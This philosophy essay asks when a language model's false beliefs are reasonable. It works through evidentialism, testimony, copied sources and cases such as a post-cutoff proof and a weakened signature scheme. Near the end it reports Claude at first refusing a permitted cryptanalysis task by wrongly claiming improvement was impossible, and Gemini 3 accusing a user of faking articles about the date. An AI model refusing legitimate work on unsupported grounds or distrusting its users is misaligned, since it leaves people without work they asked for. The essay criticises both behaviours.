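The reliabilist verdicts depend heavily on how we describe the process. The same training run is an example of both "learning from text", which is reliable, and "learning from this corpus", which is not. The actual-world version also has an odd consequence, because Vicki lives in another possible world but this model would exist in ours. If developers built enough models like it, learning from text would stop being reliable in the actual world, and the first model's belief would become unjustified even though neither the model nor its corpus had changed.

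The other two reliabilist versions also fit language models badly. Developers routinely filter ordinary training text for quality, so hardly any model learns in an environment that nobody has arranged. And if a model is never to blame for anything, every false belief it gets from an unreliable process is weakly justified, even one it made up. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar worry that Robert Audi raised about people. A brainwashed person may be as blameless as the demon's victim, but the victim's beliefs are better justified.

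Evidentialism gives the most useful answer because it separates the model's mistakes from those in its corpus. It also doesn't excuse a model for being unable to do better. Feldman and Conee compare justification to the standard for an A, which a teacher may set higher than most students can reach. So if the rewritten maps put Australia's parliament in Canberra, and the model fails to see that this counts against Sydney being the capital, its belief may be unjustified even if no current model would have noticed. It is still worth asking, as reliabilism suggests, whether the same training method would have produced true beliefs from an accurate corpus. This test is close to Goldman's conditional reliability.

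### Believing something because of the evidence

A model might have good evidence for a belief but hold it for a bad reason. Feldman and Conee describe a man, Alfred, who is justified in believing p and in believing that if p then q. He also believes q, but only because he likes the sound of the sentence that expresses it. They say that his belief in q is justified, since it fits his evidence, but not well-founded. For a belief to be well-founded, the believer must base it on evidence that supports it, and taking more of their evidence into account must not undermine that support.

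Goldman draws a related distinction. Someone is justified *ex ante* in believing a claim if they could reach it from their current state of mind by a reliable process, whether or not they believe it yet. An actual belief is justified *ex post* if a reliable process produced it. Suppose a corpus contains twelve good trials showing that a drug works and thousands of copies of an advertisement for it. One model believes the claim because of the trials, and another because of the advertisement. Both believe what the evidence supports, but if the trials had failed, only the second would still believe that the drug works.

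Defeaters matter because a well-founded belief must take account of all the evidence. If the corpus also contains a notice retracting the trials, a model that ignores the notice no longer has a well-founded belief. If the corpus then gains a correction showing that the journal retracted the wrong papers, the model's total evidence supports the drug again. But Feldman and Conee would call the belief well-founded only if the model had taken both the notice and the correction into account.

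Defeaters can also make a true belief unreasonable. In an example from Goldman, a man's parents tell him that he had amnesia at the age of seven and later developed false memories of that time. They made this up, and his memories are accurate, but he has excellent reason to trust his parents, so it would be unreasonable for him to keep believing what he remembers from that time.

To handle this case, Goldman adds a condition to reliabilism. The believer must have had no other reliable process available that would have led them to drop the belief. He has in mind processes like recalling evidence the believer already has and thinking through what it implies, not gathering new evidence. On that reading, a model with a search tool can be justified in an outdated belief even if a search would have corrected it, but not if the correction was already in the prompt.

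### One reasonable attitude or several?

So far we have assumed that a body of evidence justifies at most one attitude towards any given proposition. Richard Feldman later defended this assumption as the uniqueness thesis. Permissivists think that the same evidence sometimes justifies several attitudes. On their view, two jurors could hear the same testimony and reach different verdicts, and both could be reasonable.

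Roger White argued in 2005 against permissivism, the view that the same evidence can allow opposing beliefs. Suppose the evidence allows a juror to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent. Then the juror could skip the deliberation and take a pill that produces one of the two beliefs at random. The evidence would allow either belief, so it is hard to see what weighing the evidence would add. White thinks weighing the evidence is obviously better than taking the pill, so he concludes that the evidence can't allow both beliefs.

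Permissivists have answers to this. Thomas Kelly takes up William James's point that our aims of believing truths and avoiding errors conflict. Someone who cares more about avoiding errors will suspend judgment where a bolder person believes, and no evidence shows which of them has the balance right. Miriam Schoenfield argues that people can reasonably have different standards for weighing evidence. Each juror's own standards favour one verdict, so taking the pill is a bad idea from the juror's point of view.

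## What counts as a model's evidence?

White's jurors have heard the same testimony, but it is harder to say what a language model's evidence is. We could count the whole training corpus, only what the model's weights retain of it, the text in the prompt, or the ratings the model received in post-training. We can compare these options by asking what an ideal reader, a careful reasoner with only that evidence, would believe in each case.

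Suppose a museum announces that one of its fossils is the oldest known bird, and thousands of web pages repeat the news. A year later the museum discovers that the fossil is a forgery, and a dozen pages report this. A model trained on all these pages still believes the fossil is the oldest known bird.

### Four candidates

Herrmann and Levinstein's comparison of developers with Descartes' demon suggests that the whole corpus counts as evidence. An ideal reader of the corpus would know about the forgery, so the model's belief would be unreasonable. By this standard, a false belief is reasonable only if the corpus as a whole supports it. For example, the belief would be reasonable if the museum had discovered the forgery after the model's cutoff.

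The obvious objection is that no model retains all the text it was trained on. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits of information per parameter. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model could store about 3 gigabytes, while 5 trillion tokens of text take up about 20 terabytes. The true capacity may be much larger. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on random facts and found that the number of facts a network could memorize grew exponentially with its width.

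But they allowed up to 40,000 repetitions of each fact, and models store less with fewer repetitions. They cite earlier experiments in which models stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after seeing it 100 times. A model could easily retain nothing from a dozen reports of a forgery. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that models keep learning and forgetting facts throughout pre-training, even some that appear more than 1,000 times.

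If we count only what the weights retain, and they retain nothing about the forgery, the model's belief is reasonable. So is any other error that survives because the model has lost the text that would correct it. This seems too lenient, because a training method that stored popular claims and discarded corrections would excuse the errors it caused. It is also hard to find evidence in the weights that is separate from the model's beliefs. A model may retain the claim that the fossil is the oldest known bird but nothing about the museum's announcement.

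One advantage of treating the prompt as the model's evidence, including any web pages that a search tool adds, is that people can read it. If a user pastes in only the museum's original announcement, the model can reasonably believe it by this standard. But if the prompt were the only evidence, a model asked a question with no documents attached would have no evidence for anything, even that Paris is in France, and no basis for trusting a museum more than an anonymous blog. Models also don't always use the prompt well. In *From Evidence to Belief*, adding irrelevant passages reduced the models' confidence and accuracy.

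Ratings are the least natural candidate for a model's evidence. A rater who approves an answer is sometimes telling the model that the answer is right, so the model's errors could be excusable when raters share them, such as believing the original news about the fossil. But a rater may also approve an answer for being polite or agreeable. Herrmann and Levinstein say training on ratings makes models better at "telling users what they want to hear".

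Post-training can also change what a model says about a subject without giving it any evidence about that subject. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced how models' descriptions of their own "minds" change across stages of training. In OLMo 2, a model whose training text is public, training on example conversations made it normal for the model to speak as an AI in the first person. Training on preferences then suppressed other claims it had made about itself. The final descriptions still varied with the wording of the question, and Šekrst found no sign that they depended on the model's internal state.

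It seems best to count both the corpus and the prompt as the model's evidence. Ratings can add evidence where the raters knew something that the corpus left out. This view still faces the objection about memory, which philosophers have discussed at length in the case of people.

### Forgetting the correction

Unlike the person who can't remember where they learned Lincoln's birth year, the model in our example may have forgotten a reason for doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* calls this the problem of forgotten defeat. Thomas Senor argues that a belief should not become justified just because someone has kept it. Others, including Richard Feldman and Matthew McGrath, point out that someone who has forgotten the reason for doubt now has no reason to give up the belief, so keeping it looks like the best option.

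Theories of reasonable belief disagree about whether a believer's past matters. Imagine two models with identical weights, one trained on a corpus that included the reports of the forgery and the other on a corpus without them. On a time-slice theory, only a believer's present state matters directly, so the two models are equally reasonable in believing the museum's claim. On a historical theory, how a belief arose matters too, and only the model that never saw the reports is reasonable.

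There are reasons to be lenient with people who have forgotten why they believe something. Feldman and Conee, and separately Jennifer Lackey, argue that someone who knows they are generally careful has some support for a belief whose origin they have forgotten. In *Forget and Forgive*, Dogramaci asks what we achieve by evaluating beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks we criticize beliefs to encourage people to be trustworthy sources, and that this doesn't work on someone who has forgotten why they formed the belief.

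Neither argument helps a model much. Criticism still has a purpose even if the model can't act on it, because a developer can, perhaps by repeating corrections more often in the training text. An appeal to a model's general carefulness works only if the model is careful, and Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gives some reason to doubt that models are. He showed three models the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed articles that journals had retracted at least nine months before the models' cutoffs. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models answered that the article had not been retracted.

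The models had learned about some of the retractions. All three correctly identified the same 14 retracted articles, when fewer than one would be expected if their answers were unrelated, and they almost never said an article had been retracted when it hadn't. Thelwall doesn't know why they missed the rest. They may have forgotten the retractions, or stored them in a way that a title and abstract didn't trigger. The models often explained a wrong answer by saying that the text provided didn't mention a retraction, as if the prompt were all the evidence they had. If the weights did contain the information, the wrong answers can't be excused even by the most lenient standard.

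### Trusting what people write

A text-only model learns most of what it knows about the world from what others say or write, which philosophers call testimony. As Gelfert (2018) notes in *Testimony*, David Hume thought no kind of reasoning was more common or more useful. The question is what entitles someone to rely on testimony.

*Humeanism and the epistemology of testimony* (O'Brien 2020) sets out the usual reading of Hume, on which perception, memory and inductive reasoning justify our trust in testimony. We have often checked what people told us and found it true. If a friend says he has a new puppy, for example, you can visit and see it. Philosophers who follow Hume are called reductionists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, they require a positive reason to think a speaker reliable, and this reason can't itself rest on testimony.

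A text-only model can't check what it reads by observing the world. It can compare documents, but C. A. J. Coady objected to this kind of checking by people. If I rely on Bill to confirm what Alice said, and on Carly to confirm that Bill is honest, I either go round in a circle or never finish. A model can work out some arithmetic, and a model that processes images has another source of information. But strict reductionism, which requires evidence other than more testimony for trusting what others say, would make nearly all of a text-only model's beliefs unjustified, including the true ones, so it would not help us tell reasonable errors from unreasonable ones.

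Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid held that we may believe what people tell us unless we have a reason not to. Reid thought people naturally tend to tell the truth and believe one another, and have some sense of when not to trust someone. His critics say this allows gullibility. In one of Lackey's examples, aliens drop a notebook that appears to say, in English, that tigers have eaten some of their friends. We have no particular reason to doubt it, but we know nothing about whether aliens tell the truth, or even whether the marks mean what they seem to.

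Reid's position suits a model better, since it at least allows learning to begin. But a corpus also contains advertising, spam and fiction, and the natural honesty Reid appeals to is little reason to trust those. Elizabeth Fricker's compromise may be more useful. On her view, young children may trust their parents without positive reasons, but adults need such reasons to trust what they are told. Similarly, a model might be entitled to trust text by default early in pre-training, but once it has read enough to learn that some kinds of source are often wrong, it should trust them less.

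Lackey argues that we learn from people's words and not from their beliefs. In one of her examples, which appears in Philosophy Now's *Learning from Words*, a devout Christian teacher called Stella is a creationist but teaches evolution because she thinks she should teach what the scientific evidence supports. Her pupils can learn about evolution from her although she doesn't believe it. Zimmerman (2008), in *Learning from Words*, a review of Lackey's book, finds the argument successful, provided that the speaker's statements are reliable. On this view, a model can learn from an encyclopedia entry without meeting its writers or knowing whether they believed it, and it can even learn from text that another AI system generated. A sincere but careless blogger whose statements are usually wrong is a worse source than either.

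### Three sources or one?

Even if the museum's claim appears on thousands of pages, it can be a mistake for an ideal reader to be nearly certain of it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, explains why with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once we know the guru's opinion, learning that a thousand followers agree gives us no further reason to accept it. The same is true of rumours when each person repeats what they heard.

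Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule, which is a formula for updating a credence on new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds. A credence of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, because the claim is nine times as likely to be false as true. The rule is

new odds = old odds × P(source asserts the claim | it is true) / P(source asserts the claim | it is false)

Suppose the reader starts with a credence of 10% in a claim, and each source is four times as likely to assert it if it is true as if it is false. After one source, the odds are 4 to 9, which is a credence of 4/13, or about 31%. If three sources reached the claim independently, we multiply by four three times:

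1/9 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/9

The credence is now 64/73, or about 88%.

Now suppose that the second and third sources copied the first. Given that the first source made the claim, they would have repeated it whether or not it was true. Each of them therefore multiplies the odds by 1:

1/9 × 4 × 1 × 1 = 4/9

The credence would stay at about 31% even with 10,000 copies, but two independent sources would raise it to 64%.

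A website might republish only 40% of what a news agency sends it, but if it is as likely to republish a false story as a true one, its agreement adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a source a "non-discriminating reflector". A copier adds evidence only if it is more likely to repeat the claim when the claim is true. For example, if each of our two copiers always repeats a true claim but drops a false one 20% of the time, each multiplies the odds by 1/0.8, or 1.25. The credence then rises to about 41%, still far below 88%.

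In *When experts disagree* (2006), David Coady argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. One reason to doubt the principle is that people may be good at choosing whom to follow, which would make having many followers a sign of reliability. We would then have reason to multiply by more than 1, as with the copiers who catch some errors, but not to count every follower as a separate witness. Zach Barnett has a test that doesn't depend on who copied whom. If we could have predicted with certainty that several people would agree, their shared opinion gives us only as much evidence as one of their opinions would alone.

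So an ideal reader of the web would ask how many separate routes lead from the facts to the page. The thousands of pages about the fossil all go back to one announcement, so together they count for little more than the announcement itself. The dozen pages about the forgery may also have a single origin. But that origin is the same museum withdrawing its earlier claim, so the ideal reader would stop believing it, even though the pages repeating it are hundreds of times more numerous. A model that treated every page as a new witness would do the opposite. (How training actually weighs repeated and conflicting text is a separate question.)

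The copies are hard to identify because writers paraphrase and rarely say where they got a claim. Funding matters as well as independence. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader who doesn't know who paid for a study can't take this difference into account.

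### Who can see the corpus?

We can apply the standard to a real model only if we know what was in its corpus, and outsiders usually don't know this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored developers out of 100 for how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

The European Union now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the requirement took effect in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The Commission will not audit the content itself. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which tracks compliance, lists 80 published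 summaries and 46 models for which it found none, and describes problems with vagueness and incompleteness. Even a complete summary would be of limited use here, because knowing that a corpus includes news sites doesn't tell us whether it includes the twelve pages about the forgery.

Having the whole corpus doesn't settle the matter either. Someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 7,600 years to read a trillion words. Developers also commonly reduce web pages to plain text, which can remove the date and the author. Without dates, neither a person nor a model can easily tell whether the museum's announcement came before or after the report of the forgery.

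A few developers publish their corpora, and researchers can search them. Šekrst's study used four public corpora and 66 saved copies of the OLMo 2 and Pythia models from different points in pre-training. *LMEnt* matches facts to the passages that mention them, so researchers can see when during training a model learned or lost a fact.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches trillions of training tokens for text that matches a model's answer. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes, the tool splits the answer into tokens and, starting from each word, finds the longest run of text that also appears word for word in the corpus. It then discards any run that is part of a longer one. In an answer about Celine Dion, for instance, it found matches for her date of birth and for a sentence about how her career took off.

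A match shows that the wording was in the corpus, but the model may have learned the claim from other documents. The tool also misses sources that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with changed names. The tool worked well on passages of 7 tokens, but on passages longer than 15 its ranking score was 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method's, because every changed name interrupts a match. Judgments are even harder to trace. When *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the same approach to moral questions, 86% of the matching text was in the model's preliminary reasoning and only about 1% was in its final decision.

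Tracing a false answer to the training data finds only text that resembles the answer. To judge whether the belief was reasonable, we also have to search for documents that contradict it. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example of OLMo 3 confidently repeating a scientific claim without accounting for later corrections or retractions. Because the OLMo corpora are public, a researcher could look for the correction. If it is missing, an ideal reader might have made the same mistake. Otherwise, the researcher still has to work out whether the model failed to retain the correction or failed to connect it with the claim.

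## Which falsehoods should a model believe, and which should it not?

A model should believe a falsehood when its corpus and prompt support the claim and contain nothing that ought to change its mind. To find examples, we need claims that meet three conditions:

1. The people judging the model can show that the claim is false.
2. The model's evidence favours the claim.
3. That evidence contains no adequate defeater, meaning one that would lead an ideal reader to give up the claim.

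The first condition doesn't affect whether the belief is reasonable. Everyone might share a reasonable belief without ever discovering that it is false, but then nobody could use it as an example.

Together, the first two conditions require the judges to have information that the model could not have. If the model's evidence included their proof, that evidence would normally count against the claim. Suppose it included both the proof and a forged retraction of the proof. The model's false belief might then be reasonable, but only the judges would have the information that the retraction is forged. This is probably why Herrmann and Levinstein found it hard to think of examples. The existing examples come from gaps in the model's evidence, such as events after the cutoff, secrets, and conclusions that took a lot of work to reach.

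Evidence can favour a claim slightly or overwhelmingly, so each case also needs a credence. Nobody can calculate credences exactly, and a sensible judge could defend somewhat higher or lower figures than those suggested here.

### A theorem proved after the cutoff

Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in 1859, and mathematicians failed to prove it for more than 160 years. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had found a proof. Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The next day a group of independent mathematicians reported that several proof checkers had verified the proof.

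Now take a model whose cutoff was the end of 2024. In December 2026 a user asks it whether anyone has proved the Riemann hypothesis, and it believes that nobody has. Every reliable page in its corpus describes the problem as open. For a rough credence we can use Laplace's rule of succession, on which the chance of success after n failures in a row is 1/(n + 2). If we count each of the 165 years up to 2024 as one failure, the chance of a proof in the next year is 1/167, or about 0.6%. If h is the chance in any one year, the credence that the hypothesis is still unproved after t years is

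(1 − h)^t

With h = 0.006 and t = 2, this is about 0.99. A reader who had noticed how fast AI was improving would lower that, perhaps to 0.95. The belief is false but clearly reasonable.

The case is weaker for a model with a cutoff in October 2026. Its corpus could include the news that Claude had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, another old problem, in July (mentioned in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026), and that OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September. An ideal reader of that corpus might put h at 0.3. The credence that the problem is open would then still be 0.94 two months after the cutoff, but it would be 0.49 after two years, and the model should no longer believe it. For a model trained on text from December 2026, the belief is unreasonable from the start, even though pages that call the hypothesis unproved still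 far outnumber pages that report the proof.

A model has to extrapolate past its cutoff to have any opinion about what is true today, and sometimes it will be wrong. The best objection is that a careful model would believe only that the hypothesis was unproved at its cutoff, which is true. This is good advice about how to word an answer, but the same limitation applies to nearly everything a model knows about the present, including that Paris is the capital of France.

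The day of the announcement is harder to judge. Yates (2026) pointed out that day, in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, that a claimed proof is not yet an accepted one. A model with only Alpöge's statement in its prompt could reasonably have waited a day before believing it, although a proof already written in Lean deserved more trust than an ordinary announcement.

### Experts who were wrong about HAWK

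HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message comes from a particular sender. It was designed to withstand quantum computers, and its designers entered it in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. Cryptographers measure the strength of such a scheme by how many basic operations an attacker would need to recover a secret key. For HAWK-512, the estimate was 2^150. In July 2026 Anthropic published a better attack, which its model Claude Mythos Preview had found while working with one researcher. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, estimate that this attack needs 2^108 operations, about four trillion times fewer. That is still far more than any computer could perform, so it was true that HAWK-512 was hard to break, but false that it was as strong as experts thought.

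Before July the evidence favoured that belief. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years, and that May Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2026) listed it in NIST's status report among nine schemes that would advance to a third round. But one cryptographer, replying to NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), quoted the same report as saying that HAWK and another scheme rested on "relatively novel security assumptions" that researchers needed to understand better. And during an earlier NIST competition, researchers had broken a candidate called SIKE in an hour on a laptop.

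The most specific warning came from van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*. They showed that an attacker who knew a certain kind of symmetry in the mathematical structure behind a HAWK key could recover the key much faster, halving its security in bits. Other researchers had already found one symmetry that broke an assumption behind the scheme, and HAWK's designers had amended the assumption to allow for it. Van Gent and Pulles wrote that their work did not affect HAWK's security and thought there were plausibly no other symmetries that would easily break the amended assumption, but Mythos Preview later found one. An ideal reader in May 2026 would have known where to look for a weakness, and that specialists had looked there and were fairly reassured. A credence of about 0.8 in the published strength seems right, and 0.99 would have been too high.

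That credence should have dipped in June. In *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026) described a far more damaging attack that would work if four unproved assumptions held, though they did not claim to have broken HAWK. On 30 June they acknowledged a mistake, and the attack then appeared to be much slower than they had thought. A model whose corpus ended on 28 June had good reason to be less confident in HAWK than one whose corpus ended on 5 July. The first model would have been closer to the truth, but only because of a mistaken argument.

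A serious objection to calling any of this reasonable is that a perfect reasoner with the same corpus would have known about HAWK's weakness. The weakness existed before July 2026 and followed mathematically from the public specification. A language model, Mythos Preview, did find the attack, in about 60 hours and at a cost of roughly $100,000.

It is fairer to compare a model with a careful reader who puts a similar amount of work into the question than with a perfect logician. If the ideal reader had to be a perfect logician, no false belief in mathematics would ever be reasonable, and any model that couldn't settle every open problem would fail, so the standard wouldn't help us tell good models from bad ones. Experts had studied HAWK for two years and missed the attack, so it's excusable for a model that answers in a minute to miss it too. As extended reasoning requires less compute, we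 can fairly expect models to do more of it, and some false beliefs that are excusable now will stop being excusable.

In this case too, believing the falsehood was excusable only for a short time. According to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a security company, a cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours of its publication on 28 July, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after publication.

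### A story about a joke

Several widely used standards for elliptic-curve cryptography, which NIST published in 2000, depend on numbers called seeds that the US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied without explanation. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) describes "the best story" of their origin, in which an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, made them by scrambling a humorous English phrase. One person recalled the phrase as something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but neither that person nor the colleague who had written the code knew the details. Solinas died in early 2023.

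In October 2026 a team at Anthropic, using Claude, found that the story was wrong and that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started with the time on a computer's clock. Valsorda, who had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier, confirmed it by writing his own version of the program (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026). The clock times fall between May 1997 and April 1998.

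Until then, the phrase was the best explanation available. Experts took it seriously enough that the description of Security Cryptography Whatever's *'Jerry Solinas deserves a raise' with Steve Weis* (2023), a podcast episode, looked ahead to the point "where we find an intelligible English string". But all of this goes back to a few people's uncertain memories of events in the 1990s, and retellings add little to that. The searches also kept failing, which was evidence too. Suppose a reader began with a credence of 0.8 in the story and thought that, if it were true, searchers would have had a 30% chance of finding the phrase by 2026. If the story were false, they would certainly have failed. After the failure the credence should be

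(0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 0.74

This is arguably too generous, because the account was second-hand and came from people connected with the agency under suspicion. I would put less weight on the suspicion than on the account's vagueness, since a dull, innocent origin would have served the agency just as well as a joke. A credence of around 0.7 is enough for a model to say that the seeds probably came from a phrase, but stating it as fact would have been unreasonable.

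The reasonable credence in the story was only a moderate 0.7, so anyone looking for the answer should have spent some time on the alternatives. Searchers who trusted the story spent their effort on phrases. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the employee who gave Claude the problem didn't mention the story, and that Claude solved it in under half an hour.

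Under a more sinister theory, the NSA had chosen the seeds to plant a secret weakness. Valsorda reports that practitioners had no serious concerns about this even before the discovery. In 2015 the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes had argued that the agency was unlikely to know of a weakness that everyone else had missed for more than 15 years. Others had described a method that needed about 70 bits of freedom in choosing a seed. Choosing among clock times gives barely 30, so the new finding rules that method out. Both beliefs were false, but a model that firmly believed in the secret weakness in 2023 made a different kind of mistake from one that believed in the joke, because the evidence favoured only the joke.

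### The man who did not invent the toaster

In 2012 a group of students edited Wikipedia to name one of their friends, Alan MacMasters, as the inventor of the electric toaster. A year later one of them wrote a biography of him, which said he had built the toaster in Edinburgh in 1893. Newspapers and more than a dozen books repeated the story. It lasted until 2022, when a 15-year-old noticed the photograph of MacMasters looked doctored, as BBC News reported that year.

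The training data of a model with a 2021 cutoff would have included an encyclopedia, books and press articles that described MacMasters, with nobody contradicting them. A careful person who looked him up would have believed he was real. As with the museum's fossil, the number of pages adds little evidence because nearly all of them go back to one source. But most Wikipedia biographies describe real people, so even one source supports a fairly high credence that he existed, perhaps 0.95.

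The strongest reason for doubt is what the corpus lacked. A real inventor from 1893 should have left some trace before 2012, such as a patent, an obituary or a line in a history of kitchen appliances. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a real but minor inventor would go unmentioned in all the older text in the corpus. An invented one would certainly go unmentioned. The odds then fall from 19 to 1 to

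19 × 0.2 / 1 = 3.8

which is a credence of about 0.79. The ideal reader should still believe in MacMasters, but much less firmly. To use this argument, however, the reader has to know when each document was written, and developers often strip out the dates. A model without them can reasonably stay nearer to 0.95.

The belief stopped being reasonable once the hoax was exposed, at least for models whose training data includes the exposure. Copies of the toaster story will stay online for years, so we can use it to test whether a model gives one good correction more weight than many repetitions. Scientific hoaxes such as Piltdown Man, a forged fossil skull, can test the same thing with older text.

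### What only the judges know

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June 2026 but did not publish it until 28 July. Until then, a few people could show that a common belief about HAWK's strength was false, while everyone else reasonably kept believing it. If those few people had asked any model how strong HAWK was, they would have known that a confident answer was mistaken but reasonable.

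A larger example followed in December. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026) reports that the two companies had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, though not in NIST's newer post-quantum standards. Their joint statement did not name the algorithms. The companies therefore know that certain algorithms are weaker than the published literature suggests, but a model trained on that literature should believe those algorithms are as strong as it suggests.

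The announcement itself partly undermines each belief. Suppose a reader has a credence of 0.98 that each of ten well-studied algorithms is sound, then learns that exactly two have weaknesses, but not which two. If nothing else distinguishes the algorithms, the credence in each should fall to 0.8. The reader should still believe that each algorithm is sound, despite knowing that two of those beliefs are false. This is a version of the paradox of the preface, in which an author believes every sentence of a book but also expects it to contain mistakes. Credences make the puzzle less troubling, because a credence of 0.8 in each of the ten already allows for two errors.

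Secrets make poor public tests, because nobody outside can check that the judges are right, and once the judges publish their proof, it becomes part of what later models read. Secrecy also isn't enough, because the public evidence has to support the false belief. A judge knows how many coins are in her pocket, for example, but a model has no evidence about the number and should suspend judgment.

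### Falsehoods with no excuse

Many of the false beliefs that people worry about in language models fail the third condition. Popular misconceptions are the clearest example, and the benchmark TruthfulQA tests models on questions that tend to elicit them. One such misconception is that people use only 10% of their brains. Advertisements and films have repeated this for decades, so a corpus contains plenty of apparent support for it. But the corpus also contains neuroscientists' explanations of why it is wrong, and pages that state the myth often do so only to correct it. An ideal reader's credence in it would be well under 0.05. A model that believes the myth because it failed to retain the corrections is no more reasonable than one that failed to retain the reports of the forged fossil.

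Invented details fail the second condition. If someone asks for the birthday of an obscure botanist and the corpus gives only her year of birth, each date has a probability of about 1/365. A model that firmly believes she was born on 14 March has no evidence for that date, even if an encyclopedia would typically give the birthday of a botanist from her period. If the user asks for a guess, the model can offer 14 March, which is as likely as any other date, but it should not believe the answer. The next section, on confidence, discusses why training encourages models to invent such details.

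One of Claude's own false beliefs is harder to classify. Anthropic wanted it to improve on the best attacks against weakened versions of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. At first Claude declined, claiming that improvement was impossible. It wrote that an earlier search had failed because "there's nothing easy to find" in the most-studied cipher of its kind. After some encouragement and several days of work, it found an attack on one weakened version that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

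Claude's claim of impossibility went beyond its evidence. It had good evidence that a quick search would fail, and perhaps that a long one would, but little evidence that nobody could improve the attacks, because cryptographers had been publishing better ones for years. Such mistakes may also have a more general cause. A model learns what AI systems can do mostly from text about earlier systems. If it takes that text as a description of itself, it will tend to underestimate its abilities, though it has enough information to correct for this.

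### Refusing to believe the date

In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got early access to Google's Gemini 3. As TechCrunch reported, the model insisted it was still 2024. When Karpathy showed it news articles from 2025, it accused him of trying to trick it and said the articles were AI-generated fakes. He then realized he had left its search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model accepted the date.

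Believing that it is still the cutoff year is a different mistake from believing that the Riemann hypothesis is unproved when a proof appeared after the cutoff. A model can't know about the proof, but it can know that time has passed, because its training data describes how developers build and release models, including the delay between collecting text and release. Suppose a model's text stops at the end of 2024, its developer releases it eight months later, and people use it evenly over the following sixteen months, from September 2025 to December 2026. Without any other clue about the date, the model should assign a credence of 0.25 to 2025, 0.75 to 2026, and close to zero to 2024.

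The model may also misjudge its own training cutoff, which would mislead it further. People keep writing about a month for years after it ends, so the training data contains relatively little about the last few months before the cutoff. A model that judges its cutoff by how much it has read about each month will probably place it too early, and should guess a later date.

The corpus also gives the model no reason to deny that a particular event happened after the cutoff. Text from before the cutoff would not report the event whether or not it happened, so the two probabilities in Bayes' rule are equal and the model's credence should stay where it was. The model's mistake is to treat this lack of evidence like the one in the toaster case, where the lack of any older record did count against MacMasters because a real inventor would probably have left one.

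Gemini 3 had some reason to be suspicious, because people do try to fool models with invented news, and testers place them in made-up situations. A model that believed everything in its prompt would be easy to manipulate, and some doubt is appropriate when a user pastes in an article about an astonishing event. But Gemini 3 should already have expected the date to be later than its training cutoff, and the articles confirmed this. The reasonable response was to accept the year and stay cautious about the surprising details. If it could not check those details, it could have said that it didn't know whether they were true.

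### Useful falsehoods and fictional ones

A false belief can be useful without being reasonable. While Claude worked on AES, the researcher told it that the aim was to find new attacks, as a top researcher would. Suppose the real chance of success was 5%. A model that believed it was 50% might well have tried harder and found the attack sooner. Its belief would have been useful, but it still wouldn't have fitted the evidence. Similarly, in the work on HAWK, two copies of Mythos Preview looked into the same idea. One rejected it too early as infeasible, and the other persisted and found the attack. A research team may do better if some of its members are too optimistic, but this doesn't give any of them evidence for optimism.

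A model can usually get the benefit of a false belief without holding it. Suppose solving a problem would be worth $10 million to a developer, and an attempt costs $100,000 and has a 5% chance of success. The attempt is worth making because its expected return is $500,000, and the model can try hard while still believing that it will probably fail. Similarly, someone can strictly follow the rule of treating every gun as loaded while believing that the one they are holding is empty. Developers who want cautious or persistent behaviour can therefore ask for it directly. If they instead train the model to hold a false belief, that belief may also influence decisions they didn't intend it to affect.

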